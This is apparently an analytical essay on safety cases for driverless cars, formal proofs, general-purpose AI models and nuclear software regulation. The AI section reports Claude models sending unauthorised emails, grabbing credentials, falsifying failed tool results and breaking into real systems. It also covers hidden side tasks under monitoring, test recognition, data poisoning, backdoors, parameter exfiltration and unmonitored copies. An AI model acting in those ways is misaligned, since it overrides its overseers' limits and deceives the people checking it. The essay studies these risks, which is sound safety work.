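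A company could reasonably reply that the parts most responsible for preventing deaths haven't changed. If a simple, fixed safety subsystem catches most dangerous errors, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the trained parts change. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation, but add that retraining changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

### The record of driverless cars

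The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or more than two centuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving before putting them on sale.

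The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND distance, but the RAND test also requires a single unchanging car and no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

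The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 7.8/n, or 0.029 per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

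An outside study found a smaller effect in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and the small Austin sample showed a 4% increase. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, so the percentages depend partly on that judgement.

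Neither study covers everything a safety case would need. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, covers only cities without appreciable snow, and does not adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. The IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies don't publish their mileage.

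For a trained system, the most important limitation is that Waymo pools data from many software releases. This is ordinary practice in road safety research, since splitting the miles would leave too few for each release. The pooled figures are good evidence that Waymo's way of building and approving releases has worked so far, but much weaker evidence about the latest release. Waymo itself approves each release through its safety framework and safety case, and uses the crash record afterwards to check that process.

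### What a proof covers

The 3/n limit does not apply to a mathematical proof, because a proof covers every input in a stated range rather than a sample. The standard example for small networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

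Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 internal units, called neurons, which either pass a number on or output zero. Once the pattern of "on" and "off" neurons is fixed, the network is linear arithmetic, which a solver can handle exactly. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to try one by one. The solver therefore searches for an input that would violate the property, and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the property holds for the whole range of inputs.

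In this way, the team showed that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated limits on distance, angle and speed. The solver found a counterexample to another property, and some searches ran out of time.

The proofs of those properties are correct, but the properties don't guarantee that the two aircraft will miss each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed whole encounters. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the system's advice and an intruder flying in a straight line, they found cases that ended in a collision.

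Proofs about ordinary code have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover all inputs instead of a sample. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and for some libraries it had to repair the code before it could complete the proof, so the attempt to prove safety changed the design.

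According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library could still return the wrong answer.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification services, but the history of ACAS Xu supports their argument. Cryspen, another specialist firm, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs in its own field of cryptography kept turning up in the unverified code around verified components.

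Both kinds of proof can help with a trained system. SMIRK now applies its image filter only to objects at least 10 metres away, and that rule is ordinary code. A proof could establish that the software always follows the rule, but not that the filter recognises a road worker at 11 metres.

A large language model is harder to verify, partly because of its size. Katz and colleagues worked with networks of 300 neurons and showed that in the worst case the problem becomes intractable as networks grow. Better provers may be able to handle larger networks. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has defined a harmful answer as precisely as "an aircraft approaching from the left", which translates into ranges for five numbers. Proving that the software running a model never crashes also doesn't show what the model will write.

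### Judging the whole argument

A safety case combines test results, proofs and expert judgement, so someone has to decide how far to trust the combination. One approach is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. For example, "The test images contain no fog" is a defeater for a claim about driving in all weathers.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby, builds a method around this search, largely to combat confirmation bias. People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to notice the evidence in its favour. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the method has three parts. The writers first build a sound positive argument. They then try to defeat it and answer each defeater they find. Any defeater they can't answer becomes a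 residual doubt, which someone must openly accept before the system goes into use.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about criminals using an AI model for cyber attacks. The argument claims that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, but there is a defeater, or reason for doubt, against the evidence for this claim. The original argument leaves open whether the developer will fix the problem or accept it. Assurance 2.0 requires one or the other, and the case fails if the doubt is significant and nobody can reduce it.

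Engineers disagree about whether to express the resulting confidence as a number. Conservative Bayesian inference requires a number as a starting input, θ, which represents confidence in an argument. A number can also be compared with a threshold set in advance, which makes it harder to rationalize approval.

Confidence in a whole safety case is hard to calculate. Suppose a case needs all ten of its claims to be true, and an expert is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole case is about 60%. It could be as low as 50% if the doubts never overlap, or as high as 95% if they all stem from the same cause. Usually, nobody has measured which of these applies. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) found that the published methods can produce implausible results, and that their inventors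 had mostly supported them with a worked example.

A simpler proposal is to count defeaters. A score of 9|10, known as a Baconian probability, means the team has found ten defeaters and resolved nine. This avoids invented percentages, but the unresolved defeater may be one that could lead to a death. A team that searches harder may also get a worse-looking score than one that stopped early.

Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position. They use subjective probabilities to weigh individual pieces of evidence, but *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that they think no single measurement can capture confidence in a whole case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says the verdict is likely to be a word such as "adequate" in many situations. Such a verdict accurately reflects the state of the art, but it lets the people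 who want approval set the threshold unless a regulator does.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that authors can manipulate numerical confidence to give an illusion of rigour. It proposes a written record for each defeater, stating the reason for the doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. The record matters most when someone decides to dismiss the doubt. If SMIRK's average miss rate had had such a card, anyone who dismissed the doubt about road workers would have had to write down why.

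## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

SMIRK's developers could start their hazard analysis with what the car might do wrong, such as missing a pedestrian or braking for a traffic cone. A general-purpose AI model has no single use to start from. The same model may debug a bank's software, advise a patient and help its own developer with research, and users keep finding new uses for it, so a developer cannot identify all the hazards by going through the uses one by one.

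Developers of general-purpose models start with an outcome that would be catastrophic whoever was using the model, such as an amateur building a biological weapon. They work out what the model would have to do to bring it about, then argue that at least one step would fail. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, call this approach "upstream" and contrast it with "downstream" work on systems that have a defined purpose. Upstream cases assess a model's capabilities, meaning the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. This makes the problem manageable but leaves out most everyday harm, such as the model giving a nurse the wrong dose.

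### Inability, control and disposition

Two 2024 papers brought safety cases to general-purpose AI models: *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues. Most later work combines arguments that Clymer and colleagues set out.

An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm in question. The evidence comes from tests in which the model fails at the hard steps of, say, a cyber attack, even with good tools and prompting. A control argument is that monitoring, restricted access and other safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. A disposition argument, which Clymer and colleagues call trustworthiness, is that the model would not try.

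Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since written templates for some of these arguments. Feakins and colleagues point out that one template on cyber attacks supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack with evidence but no argument. Kelly found the same gap in conventional safety cases two decades earlier.

Inability arguments are the easiest to test, but they stop holding as models improve. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. On one remaining test, the model sped up low-level code 427-fold, exceeding the warning threshold of 300.

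### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

Those figures come from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which is a safety case, though it isn't called one. Its top claim is that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing significantly to a later catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". For example, a model with wide access inside a company or government might tamper with safety research. The report does not cover people who deliberately use the model to do harm.

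Anthropic distinguishes two ways a model could be misaligned. A model with a coherent dangerous goal would pursue it across many situations and hide it, while one with context-dependent misalignment would act on such a goal only in unusual circumstances. Anthropic's four general claims are mostly about the coherent kind.

**Its training methods are unlikely to produce a dangerous coherent goal.** Customers had widely used Opus 4.5, a similar model, without warning signs. Anthropic also thought the training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. It had no precise definition of "narrow", so it asked Opus 4.5 to score every task from 0 to 100 for this danger. No score exceeded 18, although the grader failed to run on a few tasks. Researchers who had deliberately tried to build misaligned models had also found it hard to instil a consistent hidden goal.

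**An audit found no such goal.** The auditors used simulated scenarios, examined the model's internal workings and monitored pilot use. They did find that the model sent emails without authorisation, aggressively acquired login credentials and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to eagerness to finish assigned tasks.

**The model could not have hidden a goal from that audit.** In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when they monitored its reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. This is right if the model needs many successes, since the chance of five independent attempts all succeeding at that rate is about 1 in 5,300. A model that needs only one success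 has much better odds, particularly if it can choose when to act. Another test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic places no confidence in the result, because it had not drawn out the model's full ability.

The audit methods have a mixed record. An automated auditor caught seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in an older model. One of the three it missed was quiet underperformance on research, one of the dangers the report considers.

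**Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason in secret or carry out long plans.** It could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person 2.4 minutes without writing out its reasoning. A complicated plot would therefore probably leave traces in its written reasoning. Anthropic doesn't claim that the written reasoning is complete, since models often omit things that influenced them.

The first three claims form a disposition argument, and the last supports the safeguards. Anthropic applies the claims to eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe. For each pathway, it rates how much reassurance comes from the model's lack of inclination to sabotage and how much from monitoring.

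| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing deliberately poor work across safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
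| Copying its parameters to an outside computer and running there | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Based on the ratings, the case depends heavily on the model's disposition for poor research work and skewed government decisions. Support is weakest for the unmonitored copy, because the only other factor is that someone might notice the computing power it used, which Anthropic also rates as weak. The report gives no rule for combining such ratings into "very low", so a reader can dispute individual ratings but can't check the overall one.

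### When the case stops applying

Fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, can change its disposition considerably. Anthropic therefore lists circumstances that would put the case in doubt for a later model unless further evidence supported it. They include the following:

- The developer deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely without a fresh audit. Small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation are usually exempt.
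- Reasoning ability improves by at least as much as leading models improved in three months of early 2025.
- The new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena.
- Training includes at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.
- The model does nearly all the work in a critical area of safety research, and no expert routinely checks it.

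This is a practical answer to the problem of new parameters shipping under an old safety case. The conditions can also exclude real models. Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) made three general claims, and its conditions covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Within two months of the Opus 4.6 report, the more capable Claude Mythos Preview needed its own document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

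### What the August 2026 report changed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, keeps the eight pathways but rebuilds the argument around eight claims. The claim that models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight, now comes first. Much of the remaining evidence is that no serious misbehaviour has been seen, which would count for little if models could misbehave in secret.

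The report divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. It expresses the total as a sum over the three:

R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

Here p is the chance that this kind of misalignment exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula as bookkeeping but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The claims use words such as "low" and "somewhat likely".

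One claim in the argument is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm even from pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Thezvi objects that there is little reason to expect a company that failed to detect such misalignment to contain it. That seems right, though the claim is modest and the argument depends more on such misalignment being very unlikely.

Anthropic now explicitly argues for two more of its assumptions, that its list of eight pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Thezvi disputes the first because Anthropic designed its precautions with those pathways in mind, so their success against them is weak evidence that they would work against one that isn't on the list. AMLAS keeps verification data away from developers for a similar reason.

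Anthropic also raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore changed in response to evidence, which is a point in the report's favour. Outside scrutiny was limited, since *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the report alone.

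### When a model recognises a test

A disposition argument relies on observing how a model behaves, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic describes it as the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments.

A model's ability to recognise tests can weaken the upper bound given by the 3/n rule. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in some realistic situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of n tests, only the other (1 − a)n can reveal misbehaviour. If none of them does, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/[(1 − a)n] instead of 3/n.

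Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing so in its reasoning, according to tools that read the model's internal activity. If those transcripts were a random 29%, and suspicion always led to good behaviour, the bound would loosen only to 4.2/n. They are unlikely to be random, though, because a scenario that offers a model an unguarded copy of its own parameters is probably easier to recognise as a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If the model recognises every scenario of that kind, running a thousand more adds no evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity.

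Thezvi makes a related objection to the August report's distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, arguing that the context that triggers bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

Anthropic tried several remedies for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. Researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress signals associated with being tested, and ran most of the important tests both with and without this change. They also built scenarios from real internal work and relied heavily on records of actual use. They concluded that evaluation awareness moderately affected behaviour, mainly the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, and that they had it under adequate control for now.

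A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic found that in one case the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

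The fourth incident, which bears directly on the February safety case, occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. The February report had said that security monitoring had detected no incident conceivably related to a seriously misaligned goal. That may still be true, since the models in these incidents were trying to solve their exercises throughout. But the lack of detected incidents is now weaker evidence that none occurred than it was in February.

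### Training data that passes the checks

A model that helps prepare training data for its successors could try to poison that data. According to the Opus 4.6 report, automatic filters and manual spot checks would probably catch most attempts to insert blatantly harmful data or large amounts of suspicious data. Anthropic expected that poison subtle enough to escape these checks would "struggle to compete with ordinary training" on any significant quantity of clean data.

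Anthropic's filters cover much of the training data but not all of it, and the company accepts that its checks can't rule out poisoning. It also calls its understanding of poisoning "somewhat immature". Another obstacle to poisoning is that it would take much more data than a model can write in one session. A single lapse in unusual circumstances would therefore not be enough unless the model also sabotaged something else, such as a widely used internal tool.

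Anthropic rates only one factor against this pathway as strong, Claude's lack of inclination, so the case again depends mainly on the disposition argument. That argument covers poisoning by Claude but not by a human attacker, who might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Anthropic expects backdoors to be especially hard to catch, and warns that poisoned data could contain detailed instructions for getting round its safeguards. The August claim that the risk from engineered misalignment is low therefore needs evidence beyond Claude's good disposition.

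### Tests at release or choices throughout

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to this body of work. AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in other industries. Engineers there develop a safety case from the start of design through to decommissioning, whereas Clymer and colleagues "specifically focus on deployment decisions". AI developers can't cite that record as support if they drop the practices behind it.

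Feakins and colleagues extend the same criticism to organisational culture. They read *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) as implying that arguments from culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the opposite may be true, because a powerful and opaque system depends more on the people running it. They also fear paper safety, in which a system is safe only in its documentation, and note that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has separate worries about how writing safety cases affects developers' thinking.

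Experience with Mythos Preview supports part of the criticism. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, during monitored internal use.

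A defender of the AI approach could reply that the Opus 4.6 report does argue from design choices. Anthropic avoided very long training tasks and tasks that act on the real world, because these might reward seeking power. It trained the model towards honesty and other good traits. It also used "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the task is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn to cheat more generally. The defender could add that nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from choices like these, so a record of careful decisions would prove little without tests of the finished model.

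I​n this form the reply answers the charge that such cases ignore design, but it only partly meets the demand for a through-life argument.

The report describes what Anthropic did, but it seldom covers which alternatives Anthropic rejected or how the model would have behaved under them. An ALARP argument would need both. According to thezvi, the August report also discloses that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic uses that reasoning as evidence. A record of the training could reveal this problem even if tests of the finished model did not.

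### Joining the two traditions

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is meant to connect upstream work on models with downstream work on the systems that use them. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case links social and technical claims, and a grounded case keeps established practices, such as tracing each requirement to a hazard.

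Habli and colleagues divide the safety case into four connected arguments. One covers ethical trade-offs, and another covers the wider system, including its human operators. A third covers models trained for a single purpose, using AMLAS. The fourth covers general-purpose models, with evidence from capability tests, independent audits and attempts to break the safeguards.

Their example of integration is the AI Clinician, the sepsis system. A drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose pressure is already high, so developers penalise the model during training for recommending it to such patients. A reviewer can trace the penalty back to the clinical claim.

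Habli and colleagues observe that a precisely described capability of a general-purpose model already implies a use. For example, a developer who worries that a model could help a non-expert make a known biological weapon is treating the model as a publicly available source of knowledge. That use gives the safety case the setting, user and hazard that a model with no fixed use seemed to lack.

The BIG argument is still a framework, and its general-purpose part draws on preliminary templates. It also depends on organisations sharing evidence with each other. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a commercial model can analyse its own wards and staff, but the developer holds the training records and decides when to replace the model. Unless the developer shares those records and announces each new version, the hospital can't tell whether its safety case still describes the system its nurses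 are using.

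## Nuclear assurance standards and trained systems

Before a British nuclear operator installs modified safety software, it has to analyse how the change affects safety and test the new version on equipment identical to the plant's. Its site licence also requires a formal procedure for modifications. These rules should prevent the hospital's problem of a model that changes without notice. Nuclear standards are based on the assumption that engineers wrote the software to a specification. Nobody writes the learned part of a trained system that way, which is a problem for people who would like to hold AI companies to similar rules.

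### The operator's case and the regulator's principles

ONR inspectors judge an operator's safety case against the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), which mostly set goals and leave the design to the operator. ONR's legal power over the operator comes from the site licence, which carries 36 standard conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

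ONR spent much of 2026 rewriting the SAPs. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) announced a consultation on the draft from 27 July to 18 September, with the final text due in December. The draft replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", which also covers configurable chips. ONR's consultation document (2026) describes no new principle for AI and mentions AI only as a tool that helped with the drafting.

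The draft's new risk thresholds may affect designs more. Inspectors stop asking for safety improvements below a certain level of risk. The draft raises that level from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts for the yearly radiation dose to anyone off the site. Operators would still have to meet the ALARP test, but the regulator would stop pressing them for design changes at a higher dose than it does now.

The evidence a system needs depends on its importance to safety. Operators sort safety functions into categories A to C, and the systems that perform them into classes 1 to 3. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, links each class to a failure rate per demand. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to act.

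| Function and system | Claim ONR would normally accept | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Category A, class 1 | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| Category B, class 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category C, class 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, though it would consider a lower one if software engineering improved. An operator that needs more protection has to add another system. This is part of defence in depth, the practice of relying on several independent layers so that no single failure causes an accident.

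ONR doesn't let operators multiply the failure rates of two computers, because separately written programs tend to fail together. If a category A function needs two different systems and one is a computer, the other should not be. An operator that lists several low-integrity computer systems against the same fault should normally claim no better than one failure in ten for them combined, however many there are.

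### Two arguments about the same software

Without a special justification, an operator can claim only that a computer-based system fails no more than about three times in ten. To claim a lower failure rate, the operator needs two arguments.

One argument, called production excellence, is that the developers built the software well. To support it, they show that they followed current standards from specification to commissioning, ran a quality management system and tested every function. People who didn't write the specification or the design have to check the result. The main standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61513 covers whole control systems in nuclear plants, and IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions. Neither is compulsory in Britain, but following them greatly helps the case.

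For the other argument, independent confidence building, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods. For a class 1 system, this includes rigorous static analysis, which checks the source code for faults without running it. The team also reviews the production process and the test programme.

Under ONR's guide, the argument for software should rest mainly on engineering evidence, with statistical tests in support. The guide cites IEC 61513, which describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure". It also states that about 46,000 failure-free tests are needed to show, with 99% confidence, no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. This is the 3/n rule with 4.6 in place of 3, because the confidence level is 99% rather than 95%.

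If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process, establish that similar errors haven't arisen elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. Treating the review as a formality therefore risks a lot of extra work. A developer who expects a thorough examination at the end has good reason to keep the design simple, which ONR also asks for directly.

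### Freezing a design and changing it

In Britain's Generic Design Assessment (GDA), regulators examine a reactor design before anyone is licensed to build it at a particular site. The company behind the design fixes a design reference, which lists the documents that define the design at a stated date. Later changes go through a modification procedure, and the regulators decide whether to include them in the assessment. The design reference thus serves as a baseline, and the final approval covers the version it defines rather than any reactor of the same name.

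Once a site is licensed, condition 20 of the licence governs modifications to plant under construction, and condition 22 governs modifications to existing plant. Both require the operator to classify each modification by its importance to safety and to justify it in writing. ONR can require its consent before the work goes ahead.

American operators have more freedom to change a plant without approval. The 1999 version of the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 requires an operator to get a licence amendment if a change meets any of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, and the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a different result from any previously evaluated. The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change it makes without approval, and regularly sends summaries of these evaluations to the Nuclear Regulatory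 Commission (NRC).

Appendix B to the same regulations sets quality requirements, and its third criterion covers design control. Design changes, including those made on site, must go through controls as strict as those on the original design. The organisation that produced the original design must approve them, unless the operator names another. Someone other than the original designer must also verify the design.

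These rules produce the records needed to find out whether a review changed a system. The rules don't show that reviews usually do so, since an operator can document a trivial change as thoroughly as an important one.

### How regulators changed the UK EPR

EDF and the manufacturer, AREVA, took the UK EPR reactor design through Generic Design Assessment (GDA), and EDF is now building it at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. The design's control and instrumentation systems, which measure conditions in the plant and respond to them, relied on two computer platforms, TELEPERM XS and SPPA-T2000.

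On 16 April 2009, the regulators wrote to EDF and AREVA questioning whether the architecture of the UK EPR's control and instrumentation systems was adequate. The letter, the Joint Programme Office's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), made this a formal Regulatory Issue. In November, the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators said in a joint public statement that the safety systems and the ordinary control systems were too closely interconnected. A safety system meant to protect the plant when a control system fails must not be disabled by the same fault.

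EDF and AREVA proposed a set of remedies that year, which HSE, the Health and Safety Executive and then the parent body of the nuclear regulator, recorded in its report on the third step of GDA:

- a back-up safety system that did not use computers
- one-way communication, so that the main protection system could send signals to less important systems but not receive them
- displays and manual controls built to class 1
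- lower reliability claims for the computer-based systems

Lowering the reliability claim changed the safety case but not the reactor. It did show how much protection the computers could no longer be credited with, and the back-up system helped make up the shortfall. The other three measures changed the design.

In its 2011 report on the fourth step, ONR concluded that the proposed measures addressed the significant concerns, but ONR still lacked detail in some areas. In a separate demand, *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, ONR kept the back-up system open as an issue that EDF and AREVA had to resolve. ONR reviewed their response to the 2009 objection again before closing that issue, and the regulators approved the design in December 2012.

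The companies' documents confirm the change. EDF's *PCSR*, the pre-construction safety report, has a section on the Non-Computerised Safety System in its chapter on class 2 systems. Another part of the report, EDF's *Sub-chapter 7.7*, specifies a separate platform called UNICORN for this system. The revision history of AREVA and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), dated 5 November 2012, also records a new operator terminal for the protection system.

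This is strong evidence that a review altered a design. It includes a dated objection, a proposal made in reply, a follow-up demand and a new system described in the safety report of the companies that had to build it. It doesn't measure how much safer the reactor became.

The same assessment led to changes that the regulators hadn't specified. When they asked for a better demonstration that different systems could handle frequent faults, EDF and AREVA did more analysis and found several improvements themselves. One was a new trip signal for high pressure in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor. ONR's assessor thought these changes would significantly improve safety. This supports the idea that designers can learn from writing a safety case, although in this case they did the extra analysis because regulators had asked for it.

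### A neural network under the same rules

A neural network that read a reactor's sensors and decided when to shut the reactor down would perform a category A function, so it would need the evidence required of a class 1 system.

A trained system could meet several of the demands. Its developers could run a quality management system, record where the training data came from and give the verification data to an independent team. Following the AMLAS stages would provide much of the evidence about how the system was produced. The operator could freeze the parameters, install the system without letting it act and compare its decisions with those of the existing system. ONR's guide already suggests about 12 months of on-site testing before a class 1 reactor safety system goes into active commissioning.

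Other demands would be easy to meet but would show little about what a network has learned. ONR expects tests of class 1 software to cover the branches and paths through the code. In a simple neural network, almost every input runs through the same arithmetic, so a handful of tests could cover nearly all the code. But what the network has learned is in its parameters, which code coverage doesn't measure. Static analysis has the same limit, since it can show that the program does the arithmetic correctly but not that the parameters are right.

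The lack of a specification is a deeper problem. Under ONR's approach, verification means checking that each phase of development meets the requirements set by the one before. For the network, requirements can be traced towards code only as far as training. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, says current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour. Without one, hazards are hard to analyse, because reviewers first need to know what would count as a failure.

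In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It concluded that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and it ruled out gaining significant assurance from testing alone for most AI systems. Running 46,000 random tests could put a bound on a frozen network's failure rate, as it would for any other program, but the tests would have to include rare faults that no operator has seen. With conventional software, the engineering evidence gives some reason to expect sensible behaviour between the tested points. That evidence is much thinner for a network, so the argument for its safety would have to rely on testing more than ONR's approach allows.

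Correcting errors would also be difficult. If the independent team found that the network ignored a failing sensor, the developers would have to find out why training had produced that behaviour, look for related errors and retrain the network. Retraining would invalidate much of the earlier checking.

Retraining would count as a modification under licence condition 22. In the United States, an operator would have to consider whether the new network could malfunction with a result nobody had evaluated. The operator would struggle to rule that out without a good account of how the network can fail, so frequent retraining might mean frequent licence amendments. A network that kept learning during operation would be even harder to assess, because there would be no final version to check. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in such a system is safe.

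Change control normally starts when somebody proposes a change, which leaves another gap. A frozen network may perform worse because a camera has aged or the site has started handling a different kind of waste. An operator would need to monitor the incoming data and decide in advance what would trigger new tests.

### Putting a conventional system around it

Since the regulators can't quantify the network's reliability, they focus on the system around it. In the joint paper, they recommend using the simplest suitable technology and limiting an AI component's inputs and outputs with conventional equipment. If every output the equipment lets through is safe, the plant's safety doesn't depend on which one the network produces. The UK EPR's regulators had used a similar remedy when they couldn't accept the claims made for its computers.

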